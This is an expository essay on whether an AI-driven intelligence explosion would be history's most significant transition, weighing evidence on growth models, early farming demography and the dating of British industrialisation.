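# The intelligence explosion and the claim that accelerating technological change is the most significant transition in history

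## The claim, its premises and the terms it uses

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI itself. In this scenario, AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems, the better systems do that research even faster, and advances that would have taken years arrive within months. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, and it remained speculative for decades. AI companies now delegate much of their research and development (R&D) to their own systems, and economists have begun to quantify the idea.

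Many writers see an intelligence explosion as the possible culmination of a much longer history. Humans hunted and gathered for most of their existence. Farming began around 12,000 years ago, and mechanised industry grew rapidly in eighteenth-century Britain. These writers argue that farming and industry each sped up later change, that digital technology is doing so again, and that an intelligence explosion would be a bigger step than any of them. Accelerating technological change would then be the most significant transition in history. Other writers think this account exaggerates. They argue that change builds up gradually and that people in every age have overrated the novelty of their own.

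### The argument in five premises

Broken into steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Farming and industry each raised the pace of change by a large factor.
2. The long record of population and output shows a pattern of acceleration, and that pattern has a known cause.
3. Digital technology continues the pattern.
4. AI that does AI research could produce a further acceleration, larger than the earlier ones.
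5. A faster and larger transition is a more significant one.

Therefore the transition that AI is bringing, or could bring, is the most significant in history.

The "known cause" is usually the ideas feedback loop, in which more people produce more ideas, the ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. The economist Michael Kremer modelled this loop in 1993 and, according to Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), found that growth rates over the last million years were roughly proportional to the size of the population at the time. The forecast applies the same loop to AI. If AI systems can produce ideas in place of people, the number of idea producers no longer depends on births and schooling, because a company can copy a program in minutes.

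One premise can be false while the others are true, though. If an economic historian proved that industrialization was gradual, with no jump in growth, AI that does its own research could still transform the world. The case would be weaker without the history, which supplies a precedent and a basis for comparison, but it would not collapse. And even if the history is as dramatic as people claim, AI research could still run into a bottleneck, an input or task that nobody can speed up and that limits what the rest of the process gains.

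There is also a gap between the fourth premise and the fifth, because progress in AI does not guarantee change in how people live and work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) allows for a case in which AI improves quickly at the narrow skill of improving its own algorithms while the broader abilities that raise economic output lag behind. A critic could reasonably reject the fifth premise's use of speed and size as the marks of significance.

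### Growth rates, doubling times and two kinds of curve

The usual measure of the pace of change is the growth rate of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. Economists estimate GWP for the distant past mostly from population. A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises over a period. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double, roughly 70 divided by the yearly percentage. An economy growing at 0.1% a year doubles in about 700 years, and one growing at 3% doubles in about 23. At 30% a year, the threshold economists usually use for "explosive growth", an economy doubles in under three years.

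The argument depends most on whether the growth rate stays constant or rises. The table below shows how 100 units grow over five periods. Every column gains 20 units in the first period.

| Period | Linear: adds 20 each time | Exponential: grows 20% each time | Hyperbolic: growth rate rises with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 140 | 144 | 150 |
| 3 | 160 | 173 | 200 |
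| 4 | 180 | 207 | 300 |
| 5 | 200 | 249 | 600 |

Exponential growth keeps the same percentage rate, so its doubling time is constant. Here it is about 3.8 periods, whether the quantity is going from 100 to 200 or from a million to two million. In the hyperbolic column, the quantity grows by 20% in the first period, then by 25%, 33%, 50% and 100%. The first doubling takes 3 periods, the second 1.5 and the third 0.75. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, an infinite number of them fit within six periods. The curve therefore goes to infinity at period six, which mathematicians call a singularity.

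The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff used this arithmetic in 1985 to build a toy model of an intelligence explosion, which Ord retells. In the model, computing speed doubles in two years, and the researchers responsible are themselves programs. After the doubling they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes a year, the one after that takes six months, and computing speed becomes infinite by the end of year four.

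One equation covers all three columns. It says that a quantity increases at a rate proportional to its present size raised to some power. A power of 0 gives linear growth, a power of 1 gives exponential growth, and any power above 1 gives hyperbolic growth and a singularity, where the quantity reaches infinity on a finite date (the table uses a power of 2). Ord shows that the equation leaves out a kind of growth that outruns every exponential but never reaches infinity. This happens when the rate is proportional to the size multiplied by its own logarithm.

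Many disputes about acceleration arise because people have different columns in mind. The exponential column adds more units in each period than in the one before, so it is accelerating in the everyday sense, but its growth rate is constant. In the argument above, "acceleration" has to mean a rising growth rate, because steady exponential growth would give no reason to single out one era.

After two periods, the exponential column is at 144 and the hyperbolic column is at 150, a gap of about 4%. Estimates of ancient output are far less precise than that, so it is nearly impossible to tell from a short stretch of old data which curve fits better.

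### Two definitions of an intelligence explosion

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. In the same month, Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and other researchers, published a much stricter definition, under which an intelligence explosion happens "when AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time."

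If a company's research speeds up tenfold and then holds that pace, a year's worth of progress at the old rate takes about five weeks, and a decade's worth takes a year. This clearly compresses years of progress into months. But AI capabilities are still finite on every future date, so no explosion has occurred under the strict definition.

The tenfold figure is Chan and colleagues' illustration of what could follow once AI systems do all the research, if nothing else holds them up. In their model, software quality first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, some 17 months in, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. If the series continues without end, all the remaining doublings fit into roughly two more months, and the equation reaches infinity at about month 19. The same model therefore yields both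 kinds of explosion, depending on where the reader stops. Chan and colleagues deliberately stop early because, they argue, researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can run only so fast.

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects literal infinity, and he argues that the real process would fall short of it because improvement comes in rounds. A company must design, train and deploy one system before that system can help with the next. A singularity would require the length of these rounds to shrink towards zero. If every round takes at least some minimum time, even an hour, only finitely many fit before any given date, and their total gain is finite however large each gain is. Ord still thinks a hyperbolic curve can be a good model for a while, since it might fit only briefly and still cover an enormous range of capabilities before something flattens it.

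Since no event could satisfy the strict definition, it is useful mainly for classifying equations. Cunningham and colleagues rely on it very little. Most of their analysis concerns "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems are enough to keep AI progress speeding up while human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. Such an acceleration could be gentle, and it could also peter out, which they call a growth spurt. For example, software that already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency can only become twice as efficient, however capable the AI improving it.

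The looser definition has a different weakness. It is vague about how many years of progress must fit into how many months, and how long that pace must last. Chan and colleagues concede in a note that the term is tricky to pin down, and they leave that to future work. The looser definition is still better for asking about history, because it describes something that could happen and that people could notice. From here on, "intelligence explosion" has this looser sense.

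### The present claim and the conditional claim

People in this debate tend to conflate two claims. The present claim is that the change now under way is already the greatest in history. The conditional claim is that an intelligence explosion would be the greatest if one happened. Someone can accept the conditional claim without expecting an intelligence explosion, so the two claims need different evidence.

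Chan and colleagues make only a hedged version of the conditional claim, that an intelligence explosion, if it happens, "could be the most consequential technological development in human history". Cunningham and colleagues make a weaker claim about its significance. They write that if the feedback is as strong as some expect, the consequences could be comparable in scale to shifts such as the Enlightenment.

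People easily drop the hedges when they retell the claim. In *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Olson (2026) reported for Axios that, according to Chan and colleagues, AI models able to automate their own improvement "will create" an explosion. Further down, Olson notes that they consider an explosion far from certain.

Other people deliberately drop the "if" and make a forecast. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel did so in November 2026 in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Patel (2026) expects AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. He thinks automated research will then compress so much progress into a single year that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030. His forecast implies that the fourth premise will soon come true.

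The present claim is rarer in careful writing. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026), a newsletter post, comes close to it. It cites a single week of announcements in November 2026, including a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as a sign that the transition may have begun. This is thin support for a comparison with the invention of farming. The present claim needs figures on how fast output, work and daily life are changing now, and comparable figures for earlier periods.

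Some measurements of the present exist, but they concern AI progress itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal research and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though human researchers were still in charge.

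So Anthropic made about two years of progress in one, which is a real acceleration but well short of making years of progress in months. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's heavy redactions make the acceleration hard for outsiders to check. A doubling in the pace at which one company's benchmark scores improve also doesn't show how fast the rest of the world is changing.

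### The continuity thesis

The opposing view is that technological change accumulates gradually, without sharp breaks, and that claims of unprecedented change are overstated. It is held by economic historians who see the industrial revolution as a slow spread from a few trades in a few regions, historians of technology who study what people use rather than what inventors announce, and economists who find little sign of the digital revolution in productivity statistics. They argue that "revolution" is a name later generations give to thousands of small improvements, and that diffusion, the spread of a technology from first use to general use, takes decades even for the most important inventions. They can also argue that feedback is not new. Cunningham and colleagues grant that most technologies arguably feed back into their own improvement, and Chan and colleagues give the example of computer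 chips that power the tools for designing better chips. People can doubt claims about AI without holding this view of history. The futurist Ramez Naam, for example, is sceptical of self-improving AI in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), which is a narrower subject than the shape of all history. The gradual view allows for enormous change, since steady exponential growth makes poor societies rich if it lasts long enough. But it rules out a large and lasting jump in the growth rate within a short span of years, so historical evidence could disprove it.

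## How fast the farming transition was and what it changed

The first premise is that farming sped up change by a large factor. Population is the only thing researchers can measure over a wide area for early farming, so the test is whether populations grew faster once people began to farm. Archaeologists have to estimate population indirectly because there were no censuses in 7000 BC.

### Estimating population from radiocarbon dates

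Living things absorb a radioactive form of carbon, which decays at a known rate once they die. A laboratory can estimate the age of a charred seed or a bone from how much of this carbon remains. In 1987 the archaeologist John Rick suggested treating large collections of such dates as a record of population. More people light more fires and throw away more bones, so, all else being equal, a century with twice as many dated remains had twice as many people.

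Each radiocarbon date is a spread of probability over many years, because the measurement has an error and the amount of radioactive carbon in the air has varied. Researchers add up these spreads for a whole region to get one curve, whose height represents the relative size of the population. On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope gives the growth rate.

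Crema (2022), in *Statistical Inference of Prehistoric Demography from Frequency Distributions of Radiocarbon Dates*, reviews how this can go wrong. Small samples produce peaks and dips by chance. Older remains have had longer to rot or wash away, so even a constant population can look as if it grew, and researchers often scale up the older part of the curve to compensate. Crema is most concerned about uneven effort in dating different periods. Archaeologists may be especially keen to date the first farmers in a region, and if they date those centuries more heavily, the curve will rise where everyone expects it to, so few people would suspect a mistake.

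Counting dates can also end up measuring the number of sites instead of the number of people. In one European database, one site has 184 dates, while more than half have only one. Researchers often merge dates from the same site that are close in time, so that well-studied sites don't dominate the total. A farming village of 200 people then counts the same as a camp of 30, which hides population growth. *Human Paleodemography and Paleoecology of the North Pacific Rim* (2022) adds that people may leave more or fewer remains per head when they change how they settle and use the land.

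### The boom in Europe and the foragers of Wyoming

*The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) uses 8,023 radiocarbon dates from 24 regions of central and north-western Europe. Farming reached some of these regions about 7,500 years ago and others about 6,000 years ago, so the paper counts years in each region from the local arrival of farming. After farming arrived, the population grew for about 420 years at an average of 0.172% a year, which is enough to double it. It then shrank for about 840 years at 0.024% a year and lost roughly a fifth of its peak size. The earlier forager population in these regions had grown at only about 0.01% a year on the fitted trend. Farming seems to have raised the local growth rate more than tenfold, but only for about four centuries.

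Archaeologists give early farming sites extra attention, which could explain some of that boom. But Downey and colleagues also examined a separate kind of evidence, skeletons from 101 cemeteries. Among skeletons aged five and over, the typical share aged 5 to 19 rose from 16% before farming to 27% after it. Demographers read this mainly as a sign of high birth rates rather than hardship, because a population with many children also buries many. The cemetery and radiocarbon curves are closely correlated, but both are heavily smoothed, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The later decline isn't statistically significant in the cemetery data.

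The main challenge to this picture comes from North America. *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, 2016) analysed 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by hunting and gathering throughout the period studied. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, this population grew by an average of 0.041% a year. European societies that were farming or taking up farming grew at about the same long-term rate, as did the foragers of Australia. Zahid and colleagues concluded that nobody can directly link farming to a rise in long-term population growth. They suspect that something common to the whole species, such as the global climate or human biology, set the rate. *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists* (Bettinger, 2016) welcomed the finding and called population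 growth perhaps the most telling measure of evolutionary success.

At 0.04% a year, a group of 100 people grows to about 149 after 1,000 years and about 5,460 after 10,000 years. It gains two or three people over a 60-year lifetime, so no one living through this growth could have noticed it. At the European boom's rate of 0.172%, the same 100 people would have become 2.9 billion after 10,000 years, far more than the world held before the twentieth century, so the boom had to end.

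The two findings are compatible. By Downey's figures, a population of 100 would grow to 206 by the end of the boom and fall to 168 by the end of the bust, 1,260 years after farming arrived. Over the whole cycle, that is an average growth rate of 0.041% a year. The exact match with Wyoming is surely luck, given the errors in both estimates, but it shows that average growth can easily be slow over a period that includes a fast boom. The short-term swings in Zahid and colleagues' own data are more than ten times as fast as the long-term trend, and they accept that farming could have caused swings of this kind.

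The comparison is also weak because it sets foragers on one continent against farmers on another. In Europe, growth over the full cycle of boom and bust was still about three times as fast as among the earlier local foragers. Farming probably raised the growth rate there, even though foragers elsewhere reached a similar rate without it.

The average for foragers may also have a different cause. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, point out that most forager groups in the ethnographic record grew by 1 to 3% a year. At such rates, 100 people would become billions in under 2,000 years. To see what archaeologists might be missing, they drew 5,000 dates from a simulated forager population that boomed and crashed every 50 to 100 years, then built the usual population curve from those dates. The curve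 followed the average and missed nearly all of the swings. Tax records from Sámi communities in northern Norway and Finland, which begin in the 1550s, show similar swings in real populations.

Tallavaara and Jørgensen argue that the long-term growth of forager populations mostly follows how much food the land provides. If they are right, Wyoming's foragers multiplied as the land became more productive. Farmers could make the land more productive themselves, so foragers and farmers might have had the same average growth rate for quite different reasons. World population series, which the economist Robin Hanson used to date a farming growth mode, can't settle the question because their prehistoric figures are usually assumed rather than measured.

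### Whether the booms ended in busts

If Europe's early farmers never suffered a population bust, the long-term average was higher and farming looks more like an acceleration. *Tracing long-term demographic changes* (2019) supports this view. It estimates that the population of central Europe and southern Scandinavia rose continuously, without a steep fall afterwards, and that the main rise came in the late fourth and early third millennium BC.

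Pollen is some evidence for the busts, since trees grow back when people abandon fields and pastures. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin linked to evidence of the Neolithic decline* (2026) reports that forest regrowth peaked around 3100 BC in Scania, in southern Sweden. Farming had reached that part of Europe about 900 years earlier, so the date falls within the bust that Downey's timetable predicts. Regrowth in the Paris Basin came between 2900 and 2500 BC, more than a thousand years too late for the first bust there.

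The Paris date makes more sense if busts kept happening. *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* (Kondor, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) found repeated booms and busts on top of a rising trend, with about 500 years between a typical high and the next low. It then simulated farming villages that grew, split and sent people out to found new ones. When only the climate varied, the swings were too short and too small. When the villages could also fight each other and set off further attacks, the model produced swings of about the right length. This shows that a society can produce such cycles without an outside disaster, but it doesn't prove that war caused the busts, since other mechanisms might fit as well.

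### How long domestication and the spread of farming took

Domestication was slow. The ears of wild wheat and barley break apart when ripe and scatter their seed, while domesticated ears stay whole until threshed. When people harvest and resow, they favour plants that keep their seed, and over many plant generations these take over the field. The archaeobotanist Dorian Fuller and his colleagues have traced this change in charred grain and chaff from successive sites. They argue that it took millennia of cultivation, whereas an older view held that a few human generations could have been enough. *Human-Plant Coevolution* (2022) models the same kind of delay, in which people help a plant grow but it becomes more useful to them only later, as its traits evolve.

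It is also unclear why people kept farming, since early farming often returned fewer calories for the effort than foraging did, according to *Spread of the cycles* (2024). Farming nonetheless arose independently at least six to ten times, on several continents, and farming from south-west Asia took about 4,000 years to spread across Europe. Any description of "the" agricultural revolution therefore has to specify a place.

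*Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* (2024) uses radiocarbon curves to date the main population shift in eight parts of the world. Lima, Gayo and colleagues chose these eight from seventeen because they suspected the least research bias there.

| Region | Growth begins (years ago) | Main shift (years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 12,000 | 10,440 |
| Europe | 8,200 | 6,390 |
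| East Asia | 8,000 | 5,700 |
| South America | 7,200 to 6,800 | 4,500 |
| West Africa | 6,600 | 3,900 |
| North America | 5,100 | 2,700 |
| South Africa | 4,500 | 2,600 |
| Australia | 4,300 | 2,300 |

The shifts are spread over 8,000 years. The last is in Australia, where people were foragers, so farming can't be the only cause of such growth. The precise dates are also somewhat doubtful, because Lima and colleagues found them by locating the point where one straight line stops fitting the curve and a second fits better. A population growing exponentially at a constant rate would also produce such a point, so the dates mark when populations became large, which may not be when their growth rate jumped.

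In some places, population growth came before farming. Archaeology's *Study Suggests Population Growth Spurred Plant Domestication* (2016) describes work by Elic Weitzel and Brian Codding on more than 3,500 dates from North America. They found that the population of eastern North America nearly doubled about 6,900 years ago and kept growing rapidly until 5,200 years ago. People there domesticated plants around 5,000 years ago. Their paper, *Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America*, presents this growth as a cause of domestication. The cemetery evidence from Europe supports the opposite order, but Europe received its crops from elsewhere, while eastern North America domesticated its own. Crowding could therefore explain why people invented farming in eastern North America, even if farming caused the population growth in Europe.

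### Societies that gave up farming

In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow make a different argument against the idea of an agricultural revolution. They argue that many societies farmed a little for long periods without depending on it, and that others took up farming and later dropped it. In Neolithic Britain, for example, people turned from cereals back to gathering hazelnuts but kept their herds. If people could move in and out of farming like this, taking it up did not commit every society to keeping it.

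The reversals did happen, and *Spread of the cycles* includes a model that accounts for them. When there are few people, foraging brings in plenty of food per hour. As the population grows, each extra hour of foraging brings in less because others have already taken the easy food. A farmer with spare land gets about the same return from each extra hour. Farming therefore makes sense above a certain population density, and giving it up makes sense if the population falls below that density or wild food becomes more plentiful.

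The same reasoning helps answer Graeber and Wengrow. People in a thinly settled region can go back to foraging, but once farming has raised the population to several times what wild food could support, most would starve if everyone went back. Defenders of the agricultural revolution can also point out that farmers eventually replaced foragers across most of the inhabited world. Graeber and Wengrow are right that this took thousands of years and that many people had real choices along the way. Their objection weakens the idea of a sudden, one-way revolution much more than it weakens the claim that farming raised human numbers in the long run.

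### Settlements, states and health

The most direct change was that people lived in larger communities. Downey and colleagues compared 72 farming societies with 20 foraging societies from a standard anthropological sample and found that the typical farming community was 3.7 times as large. After adding evidence from excavated settlements, they estimated that farming sites held two to eight times as many people as foraging sites.

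The first states in southern Mesopotamia appeared in the fourth millennium BC, some five thousand years after farming began in the surrounding region. Grain probably made states easier to build, because officials can measure, store and tax it. But even if states can be traced back to farming, it may be odd to call two developments so far apart a single event.

Farming seems to have made many people less healthy. Infections can spread easily in crowded villages where people live close to animals and human waste, and a diet built around a few crops can lack nutrients. Skeletons from many places are shorter after farming than before it. But the decline was not universal. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) found mixed trends in diet and body size in the central Mediterranean, even though the population there rose markedly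 when farming arrived about 8,100 years ago.

Birth rates give an indirect sense of how many people died young. Zahid and colleagues calculate that, assuming death rates like those of modern foragers, a population would grow 0.04% a year with 4.11 births per woman and twice as fast with 4.15. They cite an estimate that the move to farming added about two births per woman. If death rates had stayed the same, six births instead of four would have made each generation about 50% larger than the last. Populations didn't grow anywhere near that fast for long, so deaths must have risen almost as much as births.

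### The timescale on which farming was an acceleration

Within a single region, farming could clearly accelerate population growth over a few centuries, though growth was still slow by modern standards. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* (2024) puts regional growth rates mostly below 0.5% a year, while the world's population has recently been growing at about 1%. The case for an acceleration is much weaker over one or two thousand years, because population busts cancel much of the gain and some forager populations grew just as fast.

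Human population growth must have sped up at some point. The world had about a billion people in 1800, and if the population had always grown at 0.04% a year, there would have been only a couple of people alive 50,000 years ago. Our species is about 200,000 years old, so average growth must have been far slower for most of that time. But farming may not be the only cause of the change. The climate became warmer, wetter and more stable after 11,700 years ago, which helped wild plants as well as crops, and some genetic studies place the main human expansions before farming. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* (2024) argues that both farmers and foragers were slowly moving towards diets richer in plants, and that farming's explosive potential is hard to detect until the middle of the period since the last ice age, thousands of years after the first crops.

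Farming therefore counts as an acceleration mainly on a scale of about ten thousand years. Forager populations could grow only as far as wild food allowed, while farmers could keep clearing land and improving their crops, and over that span the difference became enormous. This supports a weak form of the premise, but not the claim that the long-term growth rate jumped by a large factor soon after people invented farming. The jump in Europe was large but did not last, so it does not refute the continuity thesis.

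## When industrial growth began and how large the break was

The first premise also holds that industry raised the pace of change by a large factor. If so, growth must have been much faster after Britain industrialised than before. The evidence is far better than for early farming, because English estates, parishes and courts kept written records for centuries. But nobody calculated Britain's national income in 1750, so historians have to reconstruct it, and they disagree about when growth began and how suddenly it sped up.

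### How historians reconstruct income and productivity

One method is to add up output. Historians estimate how much grain, cloth, iron and coal a country produced, using sources such as estate accounts and tax records, and weight each product by its share of the economy. Dividing the total by the population gives income per person. The estimate depends heavily on the weights and on guesses about trades that left few records.

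Income per person can rise just because people work more days or have more land each. Economists therefore also estimate total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour, capital and, in a farming economy, land. The standard way is to subtract the growth of these inputs from the growth of output. If output grows by 3% and the inputs by 2%, TFP has grown by about 1%. The economic historian Robert Allen did this for English farming and found that productivity was 162% higher in 1850 than in 1500. He had enough data only for farming at a few dates.

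Gregory Clark, another economic historian, estimated productivity from prices. All income from production goes to workers, landowners or owners of capital. If wages, rents and returns on capital rise on average after allowing for inflation, the economy must be getting more out of the same inputs. Clark's series covers the whole English economy from 1209, but it implies that productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, point out that this fits badly with other evidence and trace part of the problem to an error in the best-known version of the series, which created a false drop of about 22% around 1550. Clark wrote that the swings in his series were "quite inexplicable" if they were not measurement error.

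### The dispute over Britain's take-off

In 1960 the economist W. W. Rostow described Britain's industrialization as a "take-off" that lasted about two decades at the end of the eighteenth century. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole soon published national income estimates that showed growth speeding up sharply after 1780. In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised such growth estimates downwards. Older indexes had given too much weight to cotton production, which grew extraordinarily fast but was a small part of the economy.

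Estimates of overall growth can depend heavily on the weight given to fast-growing industries. In a hypothetical economy where cotton grows at 8% a year and everything else at 1%, total growth is 2.4% if cotton has a fifth of the weight, but only 1.35% if it has a twentieth.

Crafts estimated that British output grew about 2% a year from 1801 to 1831, while Deane and Cole had put the rate at about 3%. Slower growth implies a higher starting point. If output was 100 in 1831, it was 55 in 1801 at 2% growth, but 41 at 3%. On Crafts and Harley's figures, Britain was richer in the mid-eighteenth century than historians had thought, so a good deal of growth must have come before the factories. In *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (2015), Stephen Broadberry and his colleagues estimated that income per person grew slowly but steadily from 1270.

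Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (1992) that national averages hide how much some places changed. A cotton town in Lancashire could be transformed while much of the country changed little, and the average change would look modest. They also argued that the statistics miss much of the work that women and children did, as well as changes in how people organised work within old trades.

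Energy use is a useful check because it shows one fast-changing sector alongside the total. Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce the historian E. A. Wrigley's estimates for England and Wales, in petajoules. The last two columns are derived from his figures.

| Year | Coal | All sources | Coal's share | Yearly growth of total since previous date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1560 | 7 | 65 | 11% | |
| 1700 | 84 | 169 | 50% | 0.7% |
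| 1750 | 141 | 231 | 61% | 0.6% |
| 1800 | 409 | 517 | 79% | 1.6% |
| 1850 | 1,689 | 1,835 | 92% | 2.6% |

Energy use supports Berg and Hudson's case for a real break. Between 1800 and 1850 coal use quadrupled, while energy from all other sources (animals, human muscle, firewood, wind and water) rose by only about a third. But the gradualists also have a point, since coal already supplied half of all energy in 1700, before steam engines mattered, and no single decade looks like a take-off. The growth rate still roughly quadrupled between the early eighteenth century and the early nineteenth, a real acceleration even if it took a hundred years.

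### English productivity since 1250

Bouscasse and colleagues estimate productivity from wages and population, which are among the best-measured quantities over so long a period. The amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before, and a growing population pushes wages down. In its simplest form, their equation is:

log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log labour

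The number α measures how strongly extra workers depress wages. The estimate of α relies on the Black Death of 1348, which killed a large part of the workforce for reasons unrelated to the economy. It compares the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a law of 1351 was meant to hold wages down. The result is an α of 0.70, so halving the workforce raises wages by about 62% if productivity stays the same. The equation treats any wage change that population can't explain as the effect of productivity.

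The wages are those of unskilled building workers. The population figures come from village and manor records for the years before 1540 and from Wrigley and his colleagues' reconstruction for the years after. In 1630, both wages and population were almost the same as in 1300, so productivity had probably not grown between those dates. During the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together, which can happen only if productivity also rises.

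How fast it rose depends on what the model includes. The table gives growth in productivity per decade for three versions.

| Version | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | From 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| Adding capital and a model of population | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Also letting land become less important after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

The last row is their preferred estimate. Earlier drafts had different figures. Marginal Revolution's blog post *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) quotes a draft with growth of 4% a decade from 1600 to 1810, followed by a rapid acceleration. Another working paper, also called *When Did Growth Begin?*, has 3% until 1760 and 6% from 1770. The starting date is 1600 in all of them, but the size of the later break varies widely.

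The reason is land. England had 6 million people in 1740 and almost 20 million in 1860. If α stays at 0.70, a threefold rise in population should cut wages by more than half. Wages actually rose, so on that assumption productivity must have grown very fast. But in the preferred version, coal and steam make the economy less dependent on land. In 1560, almost 90% of energy came from food, fodder and firewood, which all need land. As coal replaced them, extra workers depressed wages less. The estimates for 1860 imply an effect of about 0.45 instead of 0.70, so a threefold rise in population would cut wages by about 39%, and less productivity growth is needed to explain why wages rose.

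The 5% figure is therefore not proof that little happened after 1810. Bouscasse and colleagues say that whether the shift away from land counts as productivity growth or as structural change depends on how detailed a model one uses. The choice hardly matters for the question of how fast the world was changing, because replacing forests and pastures with coal mines is a large part of what people mean by the Industrial Revolution.

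*Culture and the Great Escape*, a paper on the cultural origins of industrialization, gives a similar version of the revolutionary reading. It argues that before industry, better techniques mostly led to more people rather than richer ones. A society could escape this trap if its population stopped responding to income, or if land became less important. England escaped because land became less important, before family sizes fell. On this reading, economic growth sped up and also began to make people richer instead of mostly increasing their number.

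The date of 1600 is less certain than it looks. In the simplest version of the model, there is a 59% chance that growth began before 1640 and a 73% chance that it began before 1680. The fuller versions support 1600 more strongly, but they all assume that growth changes in steps, with one step somewhere between 1550 and 1800 and another fixed at 1810. If growth had sped up smoothly, the model would still have fitted a step. There are hints of a smoother rise in the simplest version, where growth is 3.2% a decade from 1600 to 1640, 4.2% from 1640 to 1680 and 4.5% from 1680 to 1810. "Productivity" in these estimates also includes anything the model leaves out, such as better institutions, foreign trade and colonial exploitation.

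These results don't fully agree with Broadberry's either. Income per person can rise without any growth in productivity, as it did after the Black Death, when the survivors had more land each. But by 1630 the population had recovered and wages were back at their old level, so the difference between income and productivity doesn't fully explain the disagreement about the years before 1600. That disagreement matters much more for dating when growth began than for judging whether it sped up later.

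### The size of the break over three thousand years

English productivity is only one measure of change in one country. In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, looked for measures of human welfare and power that go back to 1000 BC. Muehlhauser settled on six: life expectancy, income per person, extreme poverty, energy use per person, war-making capacity and the share of people living in democracies. Between about 1800 and 1880, poverty turns sharply downwards and the other five turn sharply upwards.

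Average life expectancy probably stayed between 25 and 30 years before industrialization, then rose by about 36 years by 2000. For comparison, Muehlhauser cites an estimate that curing all cancers would add 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States. He estimates that the Black Death and Genghis Khan's conquests each killed nearly 10% of the world's population, but he found that neither had a lasting effect on any of the six measures.

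The long flat lines before 1800 are weaker evidence than they seem. For life expectancy and poverty, Muehlhauser drew a slowly changing line to represent what historians believe. For democracy, he set every year before 1800 to zero because his dataset starts there. The energy and war figures both come from one scholar, Ian Morris, and describe only the most developed regions. Because the six curves are not six independent findings, it is less remarkable that they all bend together. Still, only an enormous error could remove the bend, since nobody thinks average life expectancy in 1700 was 66.

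*How Sharp a Turn Did Humans Take in the Industrial Revolution?* (2017), a blogger's reply to Muehlhauser, accepts the size of the change but questions how sharp the turn was. The question is fair because steady exponential growth also looks flat and then nearly vertical on an ordinary chart, so the test is whether the growth rate changed. Muehlhauser's figures for world income per person, which come from the economist Brad DeLong, stay between about 90 and 200 dollars (at 1990 prices) until 1800. Even if income had climbed from 90 to 200 between 1000 BC and 1800, it would have grown by only 0.03% a year. It then reached 300 in 1850, 679 in 1900 and 6,539 in 2000, growing by about 0.8% a year, then 1.6%, then 2.3%. Growth therefore sped up by a large factor, but over more than a century. Much of the total gain came after 1900, with the spread of inventions such as electricity and antibiotics,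 so early factories cannot account for all of it. Muehlhauser calls it plausible that industrialization was not the main cause.

Morris, an archaeologist and historian, built his figures for a different purpose, to compare East and West since the last ice age. His index in *Social Development* (Morris 2010) measures how well societies can master their surroundings and get things done. He stresses that a high score does not imply moral worth or happiness. The index follows the most developed part of each region, which in the West moved from south-west Asia through the Mediterranean and western Europe to North America.

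It has four components, each worth up to 250 points:

- Energy capture is the energy each person uses per day, including food, fuel and materials.
- Social organisation is the size of the largest city.
- War-making capacity is a judgement based on army sizes, weapons and effectiveness in battle.
- Information technology combines literacy with the means people have to store and share information.

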